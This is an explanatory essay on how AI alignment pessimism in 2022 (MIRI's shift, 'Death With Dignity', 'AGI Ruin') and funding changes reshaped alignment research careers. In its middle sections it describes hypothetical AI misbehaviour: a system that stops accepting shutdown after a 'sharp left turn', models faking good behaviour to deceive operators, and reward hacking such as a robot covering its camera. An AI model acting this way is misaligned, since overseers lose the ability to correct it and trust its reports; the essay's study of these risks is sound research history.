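# How pessimism about AI alignment in 2022 changed careers and research funding

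## Alignment research and its funders before 2022

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. A small research field formed around this problem in the 2000s and 2010s, much of it outside universities and dependent on a handful of donors. In 2022 several of its best-known researchers said publicly that the field would probably not solve the problem before someone built AI more capable than people. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the field lost one of its newest large funders. Over the next few years people and organisations moved from mathematical research into experiments on language models, jobs at AI companies, policy, public campaigning and training programmes, while some left the field altogether. Possible causes of these moves include pessimism, the loss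 of funding, much better models and a sudden public interest in AI. Separating their effects requires knowing what the field was like at the end of 2021.

### Agent foundations and empirical safety research

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agency and reasoning are. Its proponents hoped it would give alignment a theoretical base. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out and promoted this agenda. In explaining its plans for 2013, MIRI gave the "Löbian obstacle" as an example of a problem clear enough to count as mathematics (MIRI, 2013).

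The obstacle concerns a program that takes an action only after proving, within some formal system T that includes arithmetic, that the action is safe. Suppose the program considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. It first needs a proof that the successor's proofs are trustworthy, which means proving, for every action *a*:

*If T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.*

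The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. A system that proved the italicised line for every action would therefore also prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones, and its safety proofs would be worthless. The program can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system than T, but that successor must choose a weaker system again for its own replacement, and so on. MIRI's researchers knew that practical AI systems do not choose their actions by proving them safe. They studied the problem because nobody had a sound formal account of how a reasoner could rely on another reasoner as strong as itself, which a self-improving AI would have to do with each new version.

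Empirical safety researchers run experiments on existing machine-learning models. Their work includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can and will do). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early statement of this approach by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed five practical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points when its camera shows no mess can earn them by covering the camera. Researchers can study this without a theory of agency. They can train an agent in a simulated room, record both the points it earns and the dirt that remains, and test changes to the training that make higher scores correspond to less dirt.

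AI governance is research and practical work on the laws, agreements and institutions that shape AI development. Before 2022 it was the smaller part of the field, with a few dozen people working at places such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and on the policy teams of OpenAI and DeepMind.

Field-building means enlarging or improving the research community through training programmes, offices, courses and grants to newcomers. Adam Gleave explained one such grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grants report. It gave Adam Shimi, who had just finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research.

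### MIRI from 2013 to 2020

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003, according to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in clear reasoning.

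In 2013 MIRI cut back public outreach to focus on mathematics, giving largely practical reasons. Good strategic and philosophical work was hard to buy because few people could do it, whereas any mathematician with the right background could work on a well-stated problem, whether or not they cared about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Small workshops cost only about $5,000 each. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) then argued that the work was urgent because more resources help with nearly any goal, so a superintelligent system would by default have reason to take resources that people are using, even if it had no desire for power.

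Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's director, wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that the institute's aim was "deconfusion", meaning reaching the point where one can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. MIRI never expected its theorems to work as blueprints. In Soares's example, subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation confuses a child, and would have confused a good mathematician in 1700, but it does not confuse an undergraduate today, because Georg Cantor and others worked out the concepts and passed them on. Soares thought that words such as "optimization" were as poorly understood as "infinity" had been before Cantor, and that researchers could not safely aim a powerful optimiser until that changed. The work was hard to judge from outside because, as Soares conceded, the case that a given result reduced confusion at all rested mostly on abstract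 arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

In 2017 MIRI opened a second line of research and began hiring engineers. MIRI's 2017 fundraiser and strategy update (2017) describes a plan to add around ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, on top of a budget of roughly $1.9 million. The new programme still aimed at deconfusion, but by writing software. Its most ambitious strand sought an alternative to gradient descent, the method by which nearly all modern AI systems learn. In gradient descent, a training program measures the error in a network's prediction, then slightly adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network to reduce that error. The resulting network works, but nobody designed its internal reasoning, which is hard to read. Soares and colleagues wanted an equally general method that would produce systems that were transparent from the start.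 They kept the technical details private by default.

On 21 December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares could not tell whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and outsiders could not judge because so little of the work was public. MIRI stopped partly because progress was slow. Soares saw the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) as a deadline for alignment research, and judged that work moving this slowly should give way to something with a real chance of finishing in time. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others explored new directions. The leadership remained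 "quite pessimistic" about most of the other groups' proposals.

The verdict applied only to the engineering-heavy push of 2017, which MIRI had run alongside agent foundations, though later retellings can make it sound broader. In the same update, MIRI praised two new pieces of theory: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when every hypothesis one can represent may be false. MIRI later wrote that its agent-foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though the institute made no effort to expand it.

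MIRI's leaders said publicly that they had lost confidence in their main research programme almost two years before FTX failed and ChatGPT appeared, so neither event can have caused that loss. Broader progress in AI may well have contributed. Soares had written in 2018 that many at MIRI found the pace of machine learning alarming, and a slow research programme looks less promising when there is less time to complete it. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and turned to policy and public communication only in 2023.

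### Prosaic alignment

The main rival to MIRI's approach started from the opposite guess about how AGI would be built. Paul Christiano, who had written several agent-foundations papers, argued in 2016 that researchers might build AGI by scaling up and refining existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AGI and wanted alignment research to focus on it. According to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), Christiano was addressing two groups. Some people thought it was pointless to work on alignment until they knew what powerful AI would look like. Christiano answered that they might be looking at an early version of it. Others, notably at MIRI, thought that nobody could align a system built this way and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that nobody had an argument strong enough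 to justify confidence in so sweeping a claim. He added that if it were true, establishing it would be vital, because the world would then have to rely on agreements to hold the technology back.

In 2017, MIRI reasoned backwards from a good outcome and concluded that developers would need to know which cognitive problems each part of their system was solving, much as a security engineer can explain why a program has no unforeseen holes. It thought most routes to AGI would not let developers gain this understanding afterwards without years of delay. Christiano also set a lower bar for success. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes MIRI's bar as a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, and Christiano's as leaving the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as the people who built them. Christiano further expected several "saving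 throws", points at which one thing could go badly and another could still put it right. Much of the later disagreement about how pessimistic to be was already present in these two definitions of success.

The prosaic approach was strongest at OpenAI. Besides Christiano, Ngo names Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, who moved there from DeepMind in 2021. They worked on the theoretical problem of oversight, or how people can train a system on work too difficult for them to check. In Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions by splitting them among copies of a model. A new model then learns to imitate the person and the copies working together, and the process repeats. Irving proposed that two models debate in front of a human judge. Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones.

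In practice the group spent much of its effort on a simpler technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that this work had little connection with the theories that justified it and looks much like what someone interested only in capability would have done. Ngo wrote the essay with hindsight, partly from memory, and to hold former colleagues to account, so its description of their motives deserves some caution. The technique almost certainly served both safety and commercial usefulness, and this made company jobs easier for alignment researchers to justify.

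The two camps overlapped. At MIRI, Evan Hubinger spent part of 2020 writing a survey of eleven mostly prosaic proposals, and the institute later helped to set up a shared office for groups including Redwood Research, an empirical safety organisation. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed Christiano in December 2021, Christiano had left OpenAI's language-model alignment team for a new nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Amodei had also left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. The movement towards experiments on real models had therefore begun before the public pessimism of 2022.

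### People and money on the eve of 2022

Very few people did this work. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese (2022) counted staff organisation by organisation and estimated that there were 277 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in technical work and 86 in non-technical work, mostly governance. He rounded these to 300 and 100. Both estimates are very uncertain. The range for technical work was 99 to 558, and one commenter thought about 55 was a better estimate for non-technical work.

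The count also dates from September 2022, so it overstates the size of the field at the start of that year. Six of the listed technical organisations, with about 40 researchers in total, were founded in 2022. In McAleese's model, the technical field grows by some 28% a year, which implies around 230 people nine months earlier. McAleese also cites an earlier estimate of fewer than 100 people in the technical field in 2021. MIRI accounted for about ten of the 277, while OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together had about 55. The largest group, some 80 independent researchers, graduate students and trainees, belonged to none of the named organisations. McAleese later counted roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs for 2025.

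Three philanthropic funders supported much of the alignment research outside companies. The figures below come from McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), and the medians include some grants made after 2021.

| Funder | Main source of money | Grants since | Median AI safety grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Facebook and Asana | 2017 | $257,000 |
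| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | 2019 | $100,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Individual donors and other funders, including Open Philanthropy | 2017 | $25,000 |

Open Philanthropy was by far the largest of the three and tended to back organisations, often for several years at a time. The Long-Term Future Fund was the one that paid individuals to retrain or to work alone. It got a large share of its income from Open Philanthropy, so the three sources were not fully independent. Total spending was modest. McAleese quotes an estimate that donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. By 2025 Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving, was giving ten times that much in a year, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

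MIRI's funding was similarly concentrated. MIRI reported that by December 2020 it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, nearly four times its 2017 budget.

Then cryptocurrency prices rose, and some early holders donated part of their gains. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two gifts in May 2021. An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, on condition that it spend no more than $2.5 million of the money a year from 2021 to 2024 and keep the rest for 2025. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave ether worth $4,378,159. Together the gifts came to almost $20 million, more than two and a half years of spending at MIRI's 2020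 rate. The anonymous gift alone would cover about a third of that annual spending through 2024.

MIRI's 2024 end-of-year update (2024) noted that the organization had held no formal fundraiser since 2019, and attributed this to the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and to its reduced research ambitions. Lack of money did not draw its leaders away from technical research in those years. Independent researchers living on one-year grants had no such financial security.

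## The pessimistic arguments of late 2021 and 2022, and what they told people to do

By the autumn of 2021 MIRI had enough money for several years but no research plan that its leaders expected to work. Between November 2021 and the middle of 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares explained in public why they expected everyone else's plans to fail too, in long chat logs, an April Fools' Day post, a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster and a series of essays on the state of the field. The texts share a grim conclusion, but their arguments do not all lead to the same advice about what to work on.

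### The conversations of late 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from anonymous participants in an online chat, which MIRI released that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). One participant asked how he would reassign researchers if he were their dictator. He first answered "I don't know", and added that he saw no way out through hard work alone. Asked whether the main obstacle was technical or social, he chose technical. He thought that even a handful of cooperating projects or major governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later, unless the governments were willing to risk nuclear war over it. The remaining option, in his view, was to prepare for a "miracle", a surprise that showed he was wrong about the problem in some helpful way. He wanted closed machine-learning teams of trustworthy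 people who could exploit such a surprise, but did not know how to build them.

A series of debates followed. Richard Ngo argued with Yudkowsky on Discord while Soares moderated, and Christiano, Jaan Tallinn, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy joined later. MIRI deliberately left the transcripts mostly unedited. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) closed the series around the start of March.

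The participants disagreed about AI and about how to forecast it. Yudkowsky tended to reason from a "mainline", a fairly definite story of how the future would go. In the closing discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), Christiano and Shah doubted that this method suits such an uncertain subject. Shah compared it to keeping one hypothesis and dropping the rest. A defender of the method replied that people who reason with loose probabilities can lose track of which hopes are compatible, like somebody who claims to picture a number that is both odd and even. Describing one hopeful future in detail guards against that mistake. The dispute affects career choices because somebody with a single grim mainline will put nearly all their effort into work that helps on that path, while somebody who considers a wide range of futures has reason to back work that would help only in the easier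 ones.

### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field debates its ideas. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment. He thought that, at best, interpretability research of the kind Chris Olah led at Anthropic would let somebody at DeepMind warn that a model might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would not know how to fix the problem, rivals would be close behind, and the project would continue. Since survival looked unattainable, he suggested that people aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

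He gave dignity a unit. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds of survival are *p*/(1 − *p*), and dignity is the logarithm of those odds:

*log odds = log₂( p / (1 − p) )*

With logarithms to base 2, every doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. One bit can change the probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting point.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after adding one bit | Gain in percentage points |
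|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Someone who starts near the top of this table and counts percentage points may decide that nothing they do matters. Counting bits gives them a goal they can make progress towards. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* describes this as changing one's goal from "humanity survives" to "my actions raise the log odds", rather than cheering oneself up with a false belief.

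Measuring two projects by log odds instead of probability doesn't change their ranking if they have known effects on the same starting chance, because whichever raises the probability more also raises the log odds more. The choice of unit can matter to someone who is unsure how hard alignment is. Suppose a researcher gives a 90% chance that alignment is very hard, with survival at 1%, and a 10% chance that it is moderately hard, with survival at 50%. Project A adds one bit only if alignment is very hard, and project B adds one bit only if it is moderately hard. On average, A adds 0.9 bits and B adds 0.1. But A raises the overall probability of survival by about 0.9 percentage points (0.9 × 0.98), while B raises it by about 1.7 (0.1 × 16.7). B also ranks higher if the researcher calculates the log odds from the overall chance of survival, here 5.9%, instead of averaging the bits across the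 two cases.

Yudkowsky's definition fits that last calculation, but his practical advice leaned towards A. He warned against betting on a convenient assumption on the grounds that "we're all dead anyway" if it is false. He thought people who do this rarely stop at one. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. He also ruled out lying to keep spirits up and breaking ethical rules in desperation, arguing that such schemes would fail and would destroy the trust people would need if a real chance appeared.

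The date left readers unsure how much of this to believe. A MIRI staff member explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the only jokes were the title and the final answer, in which Yudkowsky half-pretends that the whole post is a prank. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it would become more hopeful if the situation improved. It did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity or hold a particular view of the odds. Not everyone there put the chance of success below 5%. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the probability of catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, though so few replies may not represent the staff. Soares had been pessimistic for years, and a newspaper reported in 2014 that he saw only a 5% chance of adequate safeguards.

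Later in the same thread, the staff member listed work they personally thought was worth doing: thinking more clearly, settling the big disagreements, and looking for new approaches to alignment, especially ones that make models easier to understand. The list also included building up groups such as Redwood Research until they were excellent at machine-learning experiments, so that the skill would exist if somebody had a good idea. A reader could therefore accept all of MIRI's pessimism and still move from theory to experiments.

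Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the aim of raising the log odds but objected to the slogan, which made him think of terminally ill patients ending their lives. He preferred a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is losing badly works out which future draws could still win the game, called "outs", and plays for those. Ladish thought this was the same strategy with a better mindset. Some commenters thought it was worse, because a card player can know what is in the deck but nobody knows all the ways AI might go well. People playing for the outs they can see might therefore ruin others they have missed. One commenter expected a hundred people playing this way to work at cross purposes. Ladish replied that people can spend most of their time looking for outs, and that too few were trying to come up with good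 plans at all.

### "AGI Ruin" and the sharp left turn

In the April post, Yudkowsky mostly took his conclusion for granted. He gave his reasons in June, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), subtitled "A List of Lethalities". He set a low bar for success, saying he would accept a powerful AGI that did one vital job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

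He thought two conditions made the problem lethal. Once a system can kill everyone, a serious mistake leaves nobody to try again. Developers also have limited time, because he expected five more of them to reach that level about two years after the first. He concluded that the first developer would need to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system, but an AI capable of that would itself be dangerous.

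The central technical claim was that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Training corrects false beliefs almost everywhere, because wrong predictions fail. Nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the trainers' wishes in every test but conflicts with them elsewhere. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares called the moment when the abilities carry over and the good behaviour doesn't the "sharp left turn". He imagined a company that trains a system in games and simulations until it follows instructions, lets people switch it off and answers moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's skills start to work far outside its training, in subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It no longer accepts being switched off, because a system that can plan well in the real world can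 work out that it will achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running.

Soares's main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and as a result humans evolved appetites for food and sex. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept those appetites rather than adopting reproduction as their goal, and they invented contraception.

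This is a single case, and critics questioned how well it fits. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, thought animal breeding was a closer comparison, because developers can shape training deliberately. He guessed that humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail far beyond it. He also saw nothing in foreseeable training methods that required a sudden leap from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as it improves. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, later set out the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and traced part of the dispute to different assumptions about how much AI will act without supervision. Soares admitted that the idea was awkward to test. He expected language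 models to answer moral questions well whether or not he was right, so good answers would not reassure him, and he thought most of the available warning evidence had already appeared. MIRI soon set up a small team to study the problem.

In a follow-up essay, Soares went through about a dozen research plans and asked whether each dealt with the left turn. One was eliciting latent knowledge, in which researchers train a second component to report what a model knows, including any plan to deceive them. Soares expected that this component would either fall behind as the model invented new concepts or keep up by becoming just as capable, in which case the researchers would have to align it too. He thought plans to make AI truthful left out the hard step, which is getting a highly capable system to keep pursuing any goal its makers choose, including truthfulness.

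Soares's judgements were more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He wanted much more interpretability research, although he expected researchers to aim too low. He considered John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will arrive at similar concepts, a real attempt to solve the problem, but doubted that it would succeed. He summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard. Most of the essay is imagined dialogue, and Soares warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans and had not shown most of the dialogues to the people in them. The essay is therefore better evidence of what he believed than of what those plans could achieve.

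### Four premises and the careers they support

These texts rest on four premises: alignment is very hard, time is short, there may be no second try, and most current research avoids the core difficulty. Christiano accepted a good deal of this. His reply to *AGI Ruin*, published on 19 June, opens with 19 points of agreement, including that AI could plausibly become catastrophically dangerous soon, that no existing plan was likely to work without much revision, and that maximising log odds is a sound rule when things look bad. In a comment, he estimated the chance of losing control to misaligned AI as nearer 20% than 99.99%. The difference comes largely from how he read the individual premises.

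If alignment is very hard, the field needs more people trying more varied ideas, or more time for them to work. Difficulty alone is not a reason to leave the field, since leaving does not improve the odds of success, or a reason to prefer theory over experiment. The pessimists disagreed about how hard the problem was. Soares complained that people wrongly thought he considered it extraordinarily difficult. He compared it to mastering any other scientific field, but somewhat harder because researchers must succeed before they have much experience with general intelligences.

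Christiano thought nobody knew yet. MIRI had failed to find a formula for an agent that lets people switch it off, but he thought this proved little, because MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. Others made the same point about the whole field, which by one count had about 150 full-time technical researchers in 2022 (fewer than McAleese's estimate), up from about five a decade earlier. They also recalled that Wilbur Wright had thought powered flight was fifty years away, only two years before he helped achieve it. Such cases show that an expert's despair is weak evidence of failure, though they give no reason to think success is near. Yudkowsky's answer to the headcounts, in *AGI Ruin*, was that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise, because the field could not tell real progress from the appearance of it. Anyone who believed that had little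 reason to recruit widely and a strong reason to work on how the field judges research.

Short timelines favour work that can pay off within a few years over long degrees and slow research programmes such as agent foundations. Soares still thought agent foundations worthwhile, but guessed that at the past decade's pace it would take a century to yield enough understanding to align a mind. He hoped that fifty people might do better than the existing three to six. The premise of short timelines also favours slowing AI down. Together with the first premise, it makes a direct case for governance, because if the research needs more time than there is, somebody should try to get more.

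Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares drew that conclusion in 2022. Yudkowsky thought that an agreement among the leading developers would only postpone the deadline unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Soares wrote that the chance of persuading AI companies not to race had passed by late 2015. He doubted that governments would coordinate, or that officials could recognise a real solution, though he encouraged people to prove him wrong. Christiano found their position hard to justify. He agreed that stopping dangerous AI by ordinary political means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thought it much likelier than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival implied. He also considered it far less dangerous than having a company seize overwhelming power through a pivotal act. His objection is strong because the less hope someone has for technical work, the lower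 the chance of political success can be while still making politics the better choice. MIRI turned to policy the following year.

The third premise, that there may be no second try, supports preparing before dangerous systems exist rather than waiting to learn from a catastrophe. It also gives people some reason to work at a leading AI company, where staff would run the first such system. That reason depends on whether safety staff can stop a launch, and in the April post Yudkowsky had imagined managers who hear the warning and go ahead anyway.

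For people choosing technical work, the most important disagreement was whether the premise counts against experiments. Christiano agreed that developers must get the critical attempt right, but objected that Yudkowsky often moved from there to the much stronger claim that experiments beforehand can teach them nothing. Deception is the clearest example. Yudkowsky guessed that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would appear only after systems could fake good behaviour. Christiano replied that researchers can study faking in advance. In his view, if they fail to solve it, the later problems make no difference, and if they solve it, they can go on to study those problems. He thought the lack of a second try did not make the science much harder, but did make things much harder for institutions, because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds a profitable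 system. Someone who accepted this could be very worried and still regard experiments on current models as the best use of their time.

The complaint that most research avoids the core difficulty is a reason to change topic within alignment but not to leave technical research, because a neglected problem leaves more for a capable newcomer to do. Soares said he would start to feel hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated plans, each of which would solve the problem if it worked, even if he expected any given one to fail. The complaint is not in itself a reason to take a company job either. In his experience, some newcomers ended up improving AI capabilities "with a thin veneer of alignment research".

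Christiano agreed that many projects missed the key difficulties and that people drifted towards whatever was tractable, but the two sides disagreed about what those difficulties were. Most of Soares's objections assume a sharp left turn, so many of them weaken together if abilities grow gradually and training keeps pace. Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky attacked particular versions of a proposal without allowing for how later researchers might improve it, and he called Yudkowsky's pessimism about interpretability unreasonable and mostly uninformed about the state of the field. A reader who could not settle this argument had a reason to spread effort across several approaches, which is a weaker conclusion than either side's.

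Readers convinced that the core was neglected might still doubt that they could work on it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that reading and agreeing with such a document does not make someone a core alignment researcher. A core researcher would need to have been able to write it unprompted, and as far as he could tell, nobody else had done so. Taken literally, this implies that almost everyone should find some other way to help.

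### Accounts of discouragement

The direct evidence that these texts discouraged people is anecdotal. It comes from people who chose to comment, none of whom reported changing jobs, so it cannot show how common the reaction was or how many careers it altered. Yudkowsky wrote in the April post that he had worked hardest when survival seemed closer to a 50% chance, had partly burned himself out, and was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. Ladish reported a conversation that April with a leading alignment researcher, whom he did not name, whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Ladish was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was. Somebody back from a safety retreat joked that each researcher there thought either most or all safety research was useless.

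One reader of the April post said it had brought them to tears and asked MIRI for guidance on mental health. Another wrote that the post, together with a report on eliciting latent knowledge, had made them realise that nobody knew what to do, and had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment themselves.

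## From agent foundations to experiments and AI companies, 2022 to 2024

In September 2022, a small team set up by MIRI and mentored by Soares began studying the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities outrun its good behaviour. The project ended a year later. Three of its six members went on to experimental work, two went into policy and one stayed with theory.

### The MIRI team of 2022 and 2023

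The main account of the project is *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a published dialogue. Bird Concept and Raemon, who help to run LessWrong, asked most of the questions, and other members of the project team added their views. Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa were the original team. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, and Jeremy Gillen followed in May. Soares met them for about four hours a day, one week in every six.

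The team began by asking how existing alignment plans would fail and how to avoid those failures. Barnett recalled that they hoped to write something like *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others on how a trained system could acquire goals of its own. They never wrote it, and instead tried to understand Soares's picture of the problem, then studied idealised versions of the reasoning an agent uses to choose actions for their results. Soares later seemed to think that this had been the aim from the start. Barnett did not remember it that way, and thought the team had lost months on work that Soares never found promising.

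Soares taught them a method for deconfusion. A researcher finds two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. The team practised on the case of Asher, who drives past a cliff on the way to work. Asher feels able to swerve off it, yet in a deterministic universe Asher could not have done so. Kwa saw only an ambiguity in the word "could". He felt competent at examining a conflict but never learned how to find one worth examining. He had heard that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley once did something similar. Theorems seemed to show that a person's preferences can't be inferred from behaviour, although in practice an observer can often guess them well. That group moved on fairly quickly to ordinary computer science and experiments,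 a stage Kwa's team never reached.

Gillen got more out of the method. He wanted the simplest model of an agent that could learn about the world without changing what its goal meant. He gave the agent a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones feeding into it. The agent could replace part of the graph with something more detailed, and its goal, which referred to other variables, mostly kept its meaning. Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. When Gillen changed the model to allow that, the agent had to predict its own future planning, which is close to the problem of self-trust behind the Löbian obstacle. Gillen patched some flaws and came to respect MIRI's older work more, but he found no insight that was new to the field.

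The team usually dropped a problem after a few days or months, having decided that it was intractable or irrelevant. Two difficulties ruled out a number of proposals. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking might reorganise its concepts or invent a moral philosophy that changes its priorities. And as a system learns, its concepts may stop meaning what its makers intended. Kwa considered these problems important but thought a full solution was out of reach for now. He also thought the team learned very little from each abandoned attempt. He argued that someone learning a skill should succeed at least half the time, and that the team was nowhere near that. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else on the team had more than a year and a half of research experience.

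The team's secrecy kept useful criticism away. Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas because he thought they were close to insights that would make AI more capable, and the team needed his approval to share the others outside the group. The fear was that his way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI. Kwa later roughly estimated a 15% chance that this way of thinking was useful and a 15% to 50% chance that it would spread, depending on how freely the team talked, for a combined risk of about 2% to 8%. He had earlier put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which triples the risk. By the end, he thought the team should have shared more. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research eventually told them that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to promise easy discoveries, and Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard this earlier. Soares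 later said he had left privacy decisions to Hebbar's judgement.

Kwa's colleagues did not all share his view. Gillen said the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but that he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life. He found the secrecy reasonable. Hebbar was still fairly excited about a research direction he had started in June, and was comfortable with problems that nobody had stated formally. Barnett was disappointed with the results but thought his understanding of alignment had greatly improved.

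Bird Concept and colleagues published a reply from Soares, who had skimmed only part of the conversation. He recalled that he had never set out to mentor anyone, but Hebbar had asked him to. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his time, and they unenthusiastically settled for occasional meetings. He thought this explained much of what looked like avoidable error. He also recalled Kwa asking how to learn such abstract skills by studying a small language model. Soares didn't see how, but told him to follow his curiosity. Soares wrote that if he had known how to solve alignment with experiments on a small model, he would have been running them.

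Kwa agreed that the project would have made no sense without Soares, since its purpose was to learn his approach. But the project was a weak test of agent foundations, because the six participants were beginners and their part-time mentor thought they would probably fail. Their year is better evidence of how hard it was to enter the subject.

### Where the six members went

Kwa wanted projects with better feedback. He was most excited about interpretability and about AI control, which is research on using models safely even if they may be working against their operators. He also gave an argument from the history of biology that he had heard from the interpretability researcher David Bau. John von Neumann worked out from first principles that hereditary information must be digital, so that errors can be corrected, but he got no further. Scientists needed X-ray data to discover the structure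 of DNA. Kwa thought that understanding intelligence might also require experimental data.

A commenter trained in neuroscience objected that theory had guided the search for DNA. In 1944 Erwin Schrödinger had predicted that the hereditary molecule would be an "aperiodic crystal", stable enough to last and irregular enough to carry information, and Francis Crick and James Watson both acknowledged his influence. The commenter thought neuroscientists still barely understood the brain after a century of collecting ever finer data, because they lacked a theory of which facts mattered. Kwa accepted that this was important context. The exchange weakens his historical argument but not his personal one, that he had spent a year unable to tell whether he was making progress.

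The research diary he began that November, *Thomas Kwa's research journal* (2023), shows what he gained. In it he describes trying to learn how KataGo, a strong Go program, plans its moves. He wanted to alter a few parts of the network so that it would choose the worst move instead of the best. Early results looked promising because very small changes seemed to be enough. Then Kwa displayed the moves and saw that the altered program was just playing in one of two corners. He planned to repeat the training with moves near the edge forbidden.

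In a second project he tested a method for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, on a tiny network whose known circuit had 11 connections. The method returned only two connections, yet its accuracy was nearly perfect. Kwa suspected a bug and wrote many tests before he found the reason. One component gave the same output for every valid input, so the benchmark could not detect that the method had left it out. Neither result has much bearing on superintelligence, but in both cases Kwa could see that something was wrong and work out why.

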